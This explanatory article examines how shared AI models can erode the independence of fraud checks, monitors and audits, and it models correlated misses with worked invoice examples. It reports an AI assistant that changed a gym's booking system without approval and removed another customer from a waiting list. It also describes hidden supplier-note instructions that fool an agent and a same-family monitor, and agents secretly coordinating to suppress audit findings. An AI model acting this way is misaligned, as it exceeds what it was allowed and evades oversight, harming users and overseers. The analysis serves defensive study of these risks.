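# Loss of independent checks when fraud detection and auditing run on the same AI models

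## What makes a check independent, and why shared AI models raise the question

Organizations protect money and data with layers of checks. One employee requests a payment and another approves it, software scores the payment for fraud risk, security staff investigate unusual network activity, and auditors review the records months later. The layers overlap so that one may catch what another misses. Organizations have begun to give some of the underlying work to AI agents, and they also use AI models for some of the checking. If the agent and its checkers run on models from the same developer, they may share blind spots, in which case the number of layers overstates the protection.

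### What an AI agent can do with a company login

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools, accounts and credentials. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, and its output can include commands for other software to open a file, send an email or release a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, lists outside data sources, a memory and a planning process as the other parts of an agent. A person typically sets the goal and the conditions that start the agent, which then works without continuous supervision. Some agents launch other agents to handle parts of the job.

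In a finance department, an agent might compare each incoming invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, which accountants call three-way matching. It might then queue the payment or write to the supplier about a discrepancy. In IT, it might install security patches on every machine the company owns. An agent can do whatever its permissions allow, which is often more than anyone intended. In one scenario from the guidance, a malicious insider tells a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting some of the evidence an investigator would want.

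A real case from August 2026 is much smaller. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an ABC News report that an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Nobody lost much, but the assistant got the user the result they had asked for by a method they had never explicitly approved.

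The Australian Signals Directorate guidance has another hypothetical scenario, this one about purchasing. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions once, at launch. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. In the audit logs, this looks like a trusted agent's normal activity, which delays discovery. Excessive permissions cause the harm, and the attack would work just as well if every system ran on a different model. But the scenario shows how ordinary a bad payment can look when a trusted agent makes it, and therefore how much an organization depends on its checks to catch one.

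### The checks an agent meets

A check is any control, such as a fraud score, a security alert review, an approval or an audit, that can stop or expose a wrong action. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, sorts checks by timing in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025). Preventive checks act before the money moves, while detective checks find the problem afterwards. The value of a detective check depends on how quickly somebody acts on what it finds.

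The oldest preventive check is a second person's approval. It applies a general principle called segregation of duties, which means dividing a process so that no one person controls all its critical stages. GAO's version separates authority, custody and accounting, so whoever may authorize a payment should not also hold the funds or keep the books. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and much of the protection comes from the risk of finding one. GAO concedes that this cannot absolutely prevent fraud, because employees can collude.

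After approval, a transaction-scoring model, a specialized statistical model, may rate the payment for fraud within a fraction of a second. Meanwhile, security monitoring collects records of logins, file access and network traffic and raises alerts when something looks wrong, and an analyst decides which alerts matter. Internal auditors test whether the organization's controls work. They work for the organization but should be independent of the activity they examine. External auditors come from an outside firm and give an opinion on the published accounts.

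People can do most of this, and AI increasingly can too. A monitor is an AI system that performs a check. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends using a secondary agent to compare new tasks with company policy before anything runs. It also proposes approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by multiple agents plus a human for high-stakes ones. This is sensible, but agreement among several agents may be worth very little if they are all copies of one model.

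Institutional friction is the combined effect of the approvals, reviews, reconciliations, audits and legal duties that slow or stop improper action within and between organizations. A reconciliation compares two records of the same money, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement. Friction delays ordinary work such as purchase orders, but it also forces a thief to get past a bank, a supplier and an auditor as well as an employer.

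### Independence as a matter of people and money

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes an ethics code for the profession, lists five threats to an accountant's judgment in its current handbook (IESBA, 2025). An accountant may have a financial stake in the outcome, may have promoted the client's position too hard to stay objective, may have grown too close to the client, or may be under pressure. The fifth, the self-review threat, is that accountants will not properly evaluate earlier work, done by them or a colleague, that they now rely on. For example, someone who valued a warehouse's stock in the spring is a poor choice to question that valuation in the winter.

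The *Code of Ethics* of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), which binds its chartered accountants, repeats the list and includes segregating duties among the safeguards. Every item on the list concerns a person's interests, loyalties or past work. That scope was reasonable for human checkers, because an auditor and a bookkeeper had separate minds.

The profession has started to extend the list to technology. ICAEW describes new provisions under which a self-review threat can arise if a tool embodies the knowledge, expertise or judgment of the accountant or the accountant's employer. *AI-related risks in audit* (2026), an article from the accountancy body ACCA, reports a similar idea in a June 2026 draft statement from the UK profession's joint committee. The draft's example is a firm that uses an AI system it helped to design. On that wording, the threat depends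 on who designed the system. If an audit firm and its client both rent the same model from an outside developer, neither is reviewing its own work in the sense these examples describe, because neither designed the model. Yet the client may have drafted its records with the same model the firm used to check them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that the old concept of independence no longer suffices. They describe independence in the professional codes as a property of people and money that an auditor either has or lacks. They propose grading it on three separate scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. An auditing agent can do well on one scale and badly on another. For example, an outside firm may own an agent that runs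 on the client's servers, holds the client's credentials and uses the client's choice of model. The proposal is backed by a mathematical model, and none of its figures come from observing real agents, but the distinction between the scales doesn't depend on those figures.

Human review is the natural remedy, and audit rules rely on it, but it may not be an independent check. ACCA notes that under the UK audit regulator's March 2026 guidance, the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the quality of an audit, whatever AI tools they use. That responsibility gives the partner a good reason to check the AI's work. But IESBA warns of automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's output even when human reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it. A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of an invoice may be signing off on the AI's opinion rather than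 forming their own.

### Why the second look has to fail differently

A second check is useful only if it catches cases that the first one missed. If it misses the same cases, it adds expense and reassurance but catches nothing new, however accurate it is on the cases the first check caught. A mediocre second check can therefore be more useful than an excellent one if the mediocre check has different weaknesses from the first and the excellent one has the same weaknesses.

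Using different people does not fully solve this. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson obtained twenty-seven versions of a program, all written independently to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Later theory attributes this to some inputs being hard for everybody, so separate programmers make mistakes on them without copying from each other. Similarly, a very good forgery will fool many careful people who have never met, and rearranging who checks whom will not eliminate the misses they share.

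Shared components can add to this unavoidable overlap. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when several checks fail together for one shared reason, such as two smoke alarms failing because they are on the same dead circuit. The fix there is obvious because anyone can trace the wiring, but shared components are harder to see in AI products.

### One model under several brand names

Training a large language model is expensive, so most software companies rent one from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer trains a general-purpose base model and then releases versions of it. A model family is the set of models from one developer that share training data, methods or a base model. A company that wants a more specialized model can fine-tune one, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as past fraud cases. Fine-tuning changes the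 model's behavior on that job, but the product still starts from what the base model learned, including its gaps. Many companies skip fine-tuning and just write instructions for the model, connect it to their own data and tools, and sell the result under their own name.

A purchasing assistant and an invoice-review tool from different vendors can both send their text to the same model, and the buyer may not know. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. One of their case studies is Breeze, a set of agents from the business-software company HubSpot, which runs only on OpenAI models.

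Staufer and colleagues warn that this dependence creates possible single points of failure, through outages, price changes or a new model version that is less safe than the last. They also see some benefit in it, since evaluators can concentrate on a few models, and 9 of the 30 products let the customer choose among providers. Their index covers general-purpose agents and leaves out specialized products, so it does not show how many fraud or audit tools run on the same three model families.

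Two products built on the same model won't necessarily miss the same problems, because they may have different instructions, see different records and look for different things. Segregation of duties works partly because a human fraudster has to recruit an accomplice, which is risky. But that logic changes a little when two agents share a model, because the same wording could mislead both into approving a bad invoice without any collusion.

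### An invented invoice and four checks

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's procurement agent handles supplier invoices. A fraudster sends a copy of a genuine invoice with new bank details, and the agent approves it. Four checks remain: a second approval, the payment fraud score, a review of security alerts on the agent's account, and an audit. In this example, each check misses 10% of frauds like this one. That figure is made up for simplicity, and real checks would differ from one another.

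Now imagine 10,000 such invoices. The second approver misses 1,000 of them. If the checks are independent, the fraud score catches 90% of those and misses 100, the alert review misses 10 of the 100, and the audit misses one. In symbols:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that each one still catches 90% of the invoices that every earlier check missed. Whatever got those invoices past the earlier checks may also get them past the next one. If it does, the next check will miss more than 10% of them. In the extreme case, where all four checks miss exactly the same invoices, 1 in 10 gets through.

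### Two questions about the same invoice

The example raises an ordinary question of reliability, since agents make mistakes and criminals will try to trick them. A finance director wants to know how often a bad payment will get past every check, and whether buying another AI monitor would help. A bank regulator has the same worry on a larger scale, because one weakness in a popular model could show up at many firms in the same week.

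The other question belongs to a wider argument about AI safety. People sometimes answer fears that AI agents will act against their users by saying that banks, auditors, security teams and courts would obstruct an agent that tried to move money or seize accounts. This argument assumes that those institutions' checks stay separate from the agents they restrain. It is weaker if the same model runs both the agents and many of the checks. A monitor's ability to spot wrong actions may then not be enough, because it could recognize one and not report it.

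There are three views on how serious this is. Ghanem and Al-Bander represent the view that shared models remove independence. For the manufacturer's invoice, the true escape rate could then be much closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 10,000, and adding more checkers from the same model family would barely change it. A second view is that independence survives in the parts of the system that don't come from a model, such as fixed payment rules, people who are personally liable, and banks and insurers that lose money when fraud succeeds. The third view is that a monitor's quality matters more than whether it differs from the agent it checks. A monitor that misses 1% of frauds may be a better purchase than one that misses 20%, even if the first comes from the same developer as the agent.

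## The case that shared models remove independence

When several checkers pass the same invoice, a finance team normally counts their agreement as evidence that the invoice is genuine. Their agreement is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Chierici, Reid and O'Callaghan point out in *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organization Gradient Institute, that a shared blind spot looks just like success. Every check runs and passes with high confidence, and nobody gets an alert because the checkers that should raise it have all missed the problem. They suggest treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

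This worry is plausible, but supporting it requires a reason to expect the checks to miss the same problems and some idea of how much harm that would do. Reliability engineers studied both questions decades before language models existed, because they hoped to make software safer by writing several versions of the same program.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the technique to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can produce extra versions cheaply. With three versions, the majority answer is still correct when one program fails, provided neither of the others fails on the same input. As with the four invoice checks, the benefit depends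 on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

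Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million cases (a figure worked back from the paper's test statistic). The actual count was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. Eight programs failed on the same case twice.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain them. Some faults came from the same misconception. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but occasionally gives the wrong answer at a computer's limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. The most experienced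 real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested only one application, with programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and concluded only that assuming independence may overstate the reliability of multiple versions. They did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Their programmers had worked separately, however. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that AI checkers built on one model are strictly worse off, because they start with the same components, while separate programmers arrive at similar ones by accident.

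### Why hard cases spoil the multiplication

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone into mathematical form. They gave each input a difficulty θ, which is the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If you choose two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

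P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate, and the variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

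The same thing happens with invoices, even when the checks share no components. Suppose half the forged invoices are crude and each check misses 2% of them, while the other half are skillful and each check misses 18%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but two checks both miss (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64% of the forgeries instead of 1%, and four checks all miss about 5 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

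Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to fail less than once in a billion, assuming that programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but with the spread of difficulty the researchers assumed across inputs, it would take seventeen. In some of their other examples, adding versions stopped helping because most programmers would get certain inputs wrong, and so would the majority vote. These examples are illustrations, because Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty.

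Fraud checks tolerate misses better than a vote does, since one alert can be enough to hold a payment. The probability that a bad invoice gets through is therefore the probability that every checker misses it.

### The chance that two checkers both miss

Ghanem and Al-Bander start with two checkers, A and B, which miss faults with probabilities pA and pB. Record a 1 each time A misses and a 0 each time it catches the fault. The average of these numbers is pA, and their variance is pA(1 − pA). The same is true for B. The covariance of the two records measures how far the misses happen together:

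covariance = P(both miss) − pA·pB

It is zero if the checkers are independent. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the miss correlation ρ, which measures how far two checkers miss the same faults beyond chance:

ρ = [P(both miss) − pA·pB] / √(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

Rearranging this gives the joint miss probability:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

The first term is the product from the invoice example, and the second is the added risk from correlation. When each checker misses 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09, so both miss with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1% when ρ is 0 and about 5%, five times the independent figure, when ρ is 0.44. When ρ is 1, it is 10%, and the second checker adds nothing.

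The 0.44 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who found that nine language models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent votes, on language-inference tasks rather than audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander convert that result into a correlation with a formula from survey sampling:

effective number of checkers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 9 checkers and an effective number of 2, the correlation ρ between checkers is about 0.44. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand checkers would provide no more information than 2.3 independent ones.

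### One shared cause and four checks

A correlation between pairs does not determine how often four checkers all miss together. For that, Ghanem and Al-Bander need an assumption about where the correlation comes from, and they borrow the common-shock model from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a shared cause makes every checker miss. The rest of the time, each checker misses independently with probability q. One checker's overall miss rate is therefore:

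p = γ + (1 − γ)q

The probability that all k checkers miss is:

P(all k miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding checkers shrinks the second term very quickly but does not affect γ, which acts as a floor. The beta factor, β = γ/p, is the share of a checker's misses that come from the shared cause. Karl Fleming introduced it in 1975 to analyze backup safety systems. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) later set out techniques for the US nuclear regulator.

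Now go back to the manufacturer's 10,000 fraudulent invoices and four checks, each of which misses 10%. At a correlation of 0.44, the common-shock model gives γ ≈ 0.046, so β is 0.46 and q is (0.10 − 0.046)/(1 − 0.046) ≈ 0.057. Four checks then let through:

0.046 + 0.954 × 0.057⁴ ≈ 0.046, or about 1 in 22.

That is 460 invoices, where the independent calculation gave one.

| Number of checks | Invoices that escape if the checks are independent | Invoices that escape if γ = 0.046 |
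|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 491 |
| 3 | 10 | 462 |
| 4 | 1 | 460 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 460 |

The second check is worth having because it stops 509 invoices. The third stops 29 and the fourth stops about two. A buyer who paid for six more, for a total of ten, would stop almost no additional invoices.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the fourth check with one that is independent of the others, such as an employee who phones the supplier on the number already on file. If this check also misses 10%, it reduces the 462 invoices that the first three let through to 46, or about 1 in 220. The manufacturer still has four checks that each miss 10%, but a tenth as many frauds escape.

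Even a weak unrelated check can outperform repeated checks on the same model. After one AI check, 1,000 fraudulent invoices remain. Further checks on the same model would reduce that to 460 at best, however many were run. A single unrelated check that misses 46% of frauds would do the same. In general, one unrelated check catches more fraud than an unlimited number of same-model checks if its miss rate is below β.

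A monitor from another vendor would not necessarily count as unrelated, though. Kohli's nine models came from seven families, so 0.46 is an estimate for checkers built by different developers. For a monitor built on a model from the same developer as the agent's model, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a β of 0.90. With that value, four checks would let through about 900 of the 10,000 invoices. Under the international standard IEC 61508, by comparison, the expected β is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for safety electronics with deliberately different designs.

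### Prompts, tools and data feeds

The language model is only one of the things that two checkers can share. Ghanem and Al-Bander also count training data, tools, hosting and guardrails, which are filters on what enters or leaves a model. If each shared component causes a common miss independently of the others, with probability γ₁, γ₂ and so on, the total is:

γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…(1 − γₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the model contributes 3%, the software that fetches the invoices 1%, and a standard set of instructions 0.7%. Together these come to about 4.6%. If the manufacturer switches the checkers to unrelated models but keeps everything else, the floor falls to 1.7%, so 170 of the 10,000 invoices still get past every check.

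The fetching software is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. If it delivers only the first page of each invoice, no model will detect changed bank details on the second, and neither will a fixed rule that reads the same feed. Ghanem and Al-Bander report a similar fault at Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Certisyn surveyed 3,413 public addresses and excluded 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the tool had returned exactly the maximum number of bytes it allowed. Anyone relying on those readings would have had the same incomplete evidence.

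Shared instructions can also remove independence. A company might write one description of what fraud looks like and paste it into the prompts for the purchasing agent, the second approver and the audit tool. If the description leaves out a type of fraud, all three prompts leave it out. Gradient Institute therefore lists using different prompts, training approaches and base models as ways to make a group of AI agents more diverse.

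Retraining the same kind of model does not reliably produce an independent check either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors caused by random choices in training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can fix the first kind but does little about the second. For example, a type of fraud that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. If it is absent, every model trained on that sample may miss it. The paper's proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models, but the problem applies to anyone relying on two monitors trained on the same past frauds to have different gaps.

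Treating γ as a fixed frequency, as above, is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks. Someone who finds wording that fools one model family will use it again, so a larger share of frauds will exploit the shared weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a supplier's note with hidden instructions that stop the purchasing agent from flagging a discrepancy. They expect the same wording to deceive a monitor that runs on a model from the same developer. For a fraud designed this way, the chance of a shared miss could be far higher than the average for ordinary errors.

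### An internal audit on the agent's own model

The invoice calculation also leaves out the procurement agent, which has already approved all of these invoices. If the agent runs on the same model as the checks, the invoices that reach them are disproportionately the ones that model misses, so each check would miss more than its usual 10%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the size of this effect for an internal audit. In their scenario, a company's audit team runs a second agent over the first agent's work, with the same model family, the same connecting software, and activity logs kept by the provider. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that β is 0.90, so γ is 0.09 and q is about 0.011. Both agents then miss 9.01% of all faults. Since the first agent alone misses 10%, the second misses 90.1% of what the first one missed and catches only 9.9%. They also assume a 0.6 probability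 that the internal team reports what its agent finds:

0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%

If the first agent missed 1,000 faults, the second would catch 99 of them and the team would report 59. These figures cover only faults that leave a trace in the logs, such as the supplier's hidden instructions or a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. The scenario also includes an employee who rewrites the log afterwards and two agents that secretly coordinate to suppress a finding. The audit does not detect either of these, whatever the values of β and the reporting probability, because the company has no tamper-evident records to examine.

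Hiring an outside auditor makes little difference if the model stays the same. An external firm that has better records but uses the agent's own model family finds and reports 8.9% of each kind of fault except rewritten logs. An internal team finds and reports at least 51.6% of every kind if it uses another developer's model, tamper-evident records and a deterministic check, which is a fixed rule or calculation that involves no learned model and always gives the same answer for the same input. That figure falls to 30.6% under a less generous assumption about how much the new setup reduces shared misses.

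Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs for these rates instead of measuring them. When they vary β from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. But they assume a strong connection between the two agents throughout that range, and that connection is the point in dispute. The calculation also excludes anything the human auditors find themselves, so it describes what the second agent contributes and would understate what an audit catches when people also test transactions.

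### Why each firm might still choose the shared model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why companies might use shared models even if doing so is a weakness. In its example, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either evaluator. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining applicant on its list.

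"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire in turn from the same candidates, each using either a shared algorithm or its own human evaluator. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the humans' at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. When both use it, the firm that chooses second loses a fresh opinion. If the algorithm has overrated the candidate it ranks second, that firm hires the overrated person, whereas its own evaluator might have spotted someone better. This loss occurs in normal conditions, without an attack or an economic shock.

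Fraud checking differs from hiring because two checkers do not compete for an invoice the way firms compete for applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result also depends on how large the algorithm's advantage is, since sharing an algorithm that is accurate enough is better for everyone. But the same incentive applies to fraud checks. A bank that buys the most accurate fraud monitor on the market gets the whole benefit of that accuracy, but bears only part of the harm if its customers' and suppliers' checks end up missing the same fraud as its own.

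### What the model leaves uncertain

The common-shock model treats the shared components as independent of each other, which overstates γ if two of them fail for the same reason. It also has no penalty for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every invoice would score perfectly.

The larger problem is that γ is unknown for real monitors. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that β has not been measured for audits of AI agents. Their 0.046 depends on a correlation from a different kind of task, and even a perfect measurement of that correlation would give only an upper bound on γ. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their study, pointed out that the same pairwise figures could come from faults of varying difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, with no fault that every checker is certain to miss. In one such model with the same miss rate and correlation, 3.2% of faults escape three checkers and 0.94% escape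 nine. That share keeps falling as checkers are added, whereas with a shared cause it stays at about 4.6%.

In the most favorable pattern that fits the same pairwise figures, every checker catches about 80% of the frauds, and each independently misses about half of the rest. Of the 10,000 fraudulent invoices, 1,000 would then escape one check, 494 would escape two, 244 three and 120 four. A final rate of 1 in 83 is much better than 1 in 22, which weakens the case against adding more same-model checkers, but it is still 120 times the independent estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the real correlation is lower than 0.44, fewer frauds would escape multiple checks, but even a correlation of 0.05 could leave 55 invoices in 10,000 undetected however many of these checkers were added.

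Measuring the floor would take at least three checkers tested on the same faults, because results from two cannot show whether shared misses have a common cause or whether some faults are just harder to catch. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. Fraud checks fail much more often, so their independence should be easier to test. In a test with 1,000 planted frauds, a floor of 4.6% would show up as about 46 invoices that every checker missed. The frauds have to be planted because, in a company's real accounts, a fraudulent invoice that every checker missed looks like any other paid bill.

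## The case that rules, people and opposed interests preserve independence

The escape rates calculated so far are for checkers built on language models, but other safeguards also protect a company's money. Payment software blocks any transfer above a fixed limit. The bank keeps its own record of what left the account. A supplier who hasn't been paid will eventually phone to ask about the payment. None of these safeguards depends on a base model, so none can inherit its blind spots. With enough of them, a company could run its purchasing agent and all its AI monitors on the same model and still catch most of what the monitors miss.

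### Checks that involve no language model

Many of the oldest controls in accounting, such as three-way matching and bank reconciliation, are deterministic checks. Under dual approval, payment software won't release a transfer until two people have logged in and authorized it. In a confirmation, an auditor writes directly to a client's bank or customers to ask what balance they have on record.

A fixed rule can be wrong, but for different reasons from a language model. It isn't trained on data that may have gaps, and instructions hidden in a supplier's note won't change the result of a subtraction.

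This kind of check can reduce the amount of fraud that repeated AI checks still miss. A rule that compares the bank details on each invoice with the details on file would stop all 460 forged invoices that escaped four AI checks in the common-shock model, provided the file is correct.

Other checks work because somebody has something to gain or lose. A lender wants to know that a borrower's inventory exists, because the inventory secures the loan. A short seller borrows a company's shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they can make money by exposing false accounts. A whistleblower may act out of anger or honesty, and a court can force a company to hand over records. These people still have a reason to investigate after an AI monitor has approved the accounts, and a fraudster would struggle to recruit them all.

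### Narayanan and Kapoor on layers and slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect AI to transform the economy over decades while people and organizations keep control.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that AI spreads slowly, because somebody has to turn a method into a product and organizations then have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. This takes longest where mistakes are serious. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as estimating insurance risk, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only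 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That study is now more than two years old and measured people's own use of AI tools, so it is weak evidence about how quickly finance departments will give agents access to payments.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to the fear that an AI system will pursue a goal its users never intended. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that if it broke the law to finish an errand, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that got past this stage would still face financial controls, safety regulation and other institutional checks. They want many kinds of defense, including narrow permissions, audits, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold.

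Their list also includes language models that judge whether other systems' actions are safe, and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones. Some of their layers could therefore run on the same model under different product names.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning supports this objection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, they oppose relying on limits on who can get powerful AI, because such a policy has a single chokepoint. They prefer to spread defenses across society. A bank whose fraud alerts, approvals and audits all depend on one developer also has a single chokepoint.

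The reply also limits the argument about speed to jobs, where they expect gradual effects because adoption is slow. For misuse, they say, what matters is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. A criminal can use this month's model to forge invoices aimed at a company that last updated its controls in 2015. *AI is not normal technology*, a response on the LessWrong forum, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will continue to resemble past technologies. This is a fair objection to the long-range forecast, but a weaker one to the claim that existing financial controls would catch a bad payment now.

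### How companies find fraud

Evidence for that claim can come from records of how frauds are discovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, regularly surveys them about occupational fraud, which employees, managers and owners commit against their own organizations. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000.

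| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median months it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |

Document examination, accidental discovery, police and confessions account for most of the remainder. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Customers and vendors are especially useful because they have their own records of a transaction and can notice a problem without relying on the company's software.

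These figures support the view that people preserve independence. Automated monitoring made the first discovery in only 3% of cases, so a flaw shared by every automated monitor would not have affected most of the discoveries. But a typical fraud discovered through a tip had already lasted a year, and an agent that handles hundreds of invoices a day could do a lot of damage in that time.

The sample has serious limits. ACFE received 10,276 responses to an online survey and could use 2,402 of them. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and ACFE counted the case only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud. About 43% of the cases came from the United States and Canada. The table omits undetected fraud, so it cannot show what proportion of all fraud each method catches. It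 also omits attacks by outsiders, including the forged invoice in the manufacturer's example.

The 3% probably understates what automated monitoring contributes. A payment that software blocked would rarely become a case for an investigator, and only 49% of the organizations had proactive data monitoring. Those with it had a median loss of $70,000, compared with $150,000 for the others. Organizations that pay for monitoring may also have better controls in general, so the gap doesn't prove that monitoring reduced the losses.

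The figures are also weak evidence about short sellers. Shareholders and owners supplied 1% of the tips and competitors 2%, but only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, which are what short sellers look for. Only some detected frauds reach court, since organizations referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Of those referrals, 72% led to a conviction.

It's also unclear how well tips would work against an AI agent. A supplier would still notice a missing payment, but a colleague would have much less evidence for suspecting an agent than a human clerk. In ACFE's cases, 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, and signs such as living beyond one's means don't apply to an agent.

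### When the reviewer reads the model's summary

How much human approval adds to an AI monitor's review depends on what the human reads. Suppose an employee at the manufacturer approves invoices after the monitor reviews them. She may notice the changed bank details if she compares the invoice with the supplier's record, but she can't catch the fraud, however careful she is, if she reads only a three-line summary that confirms the quantities match and omits the bank details.

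The cost of this is easy to calculate. Let pA be the monitor's miss rate, pH the employee's miss rate when she examines the documents herself, and a the share of cases in which she relies on the summary. Assume that the summary never mentions a problem the monitor missed, and that the two would otherwise miss frauds independently. Then:

P(both miss) = pA × [a + (1 − a) × pH]

With both miss rates at 10%, 100 of the 10,000 forged invoices escape detection if she always reads the documents, 550 if she relies on the summary half the time, and 910 if she relies on it nine times out of ten. In the last case, the company pays for a human check that catches 90 of the 1,000 forged invoices the monitor missed.

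Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this objection. They write that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person ends up approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer monitoring that brings people in only when necessary. But if an AI monitor decides when a person is needed, nobody looks at the cases it misses.

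Fraud teams already use language models to select and summarize evidence. In *AI in financial crime prevention* (Ciobanu, 2026), Ivan Stefanov, who runs the fraud-software company NOTO, said the models are too slow to score payments as they happen but useful for sorting alerts and summarizing cases. He warned that a convincing but inaccurate summary could cause an investigator to miss a person or company under sanctions.

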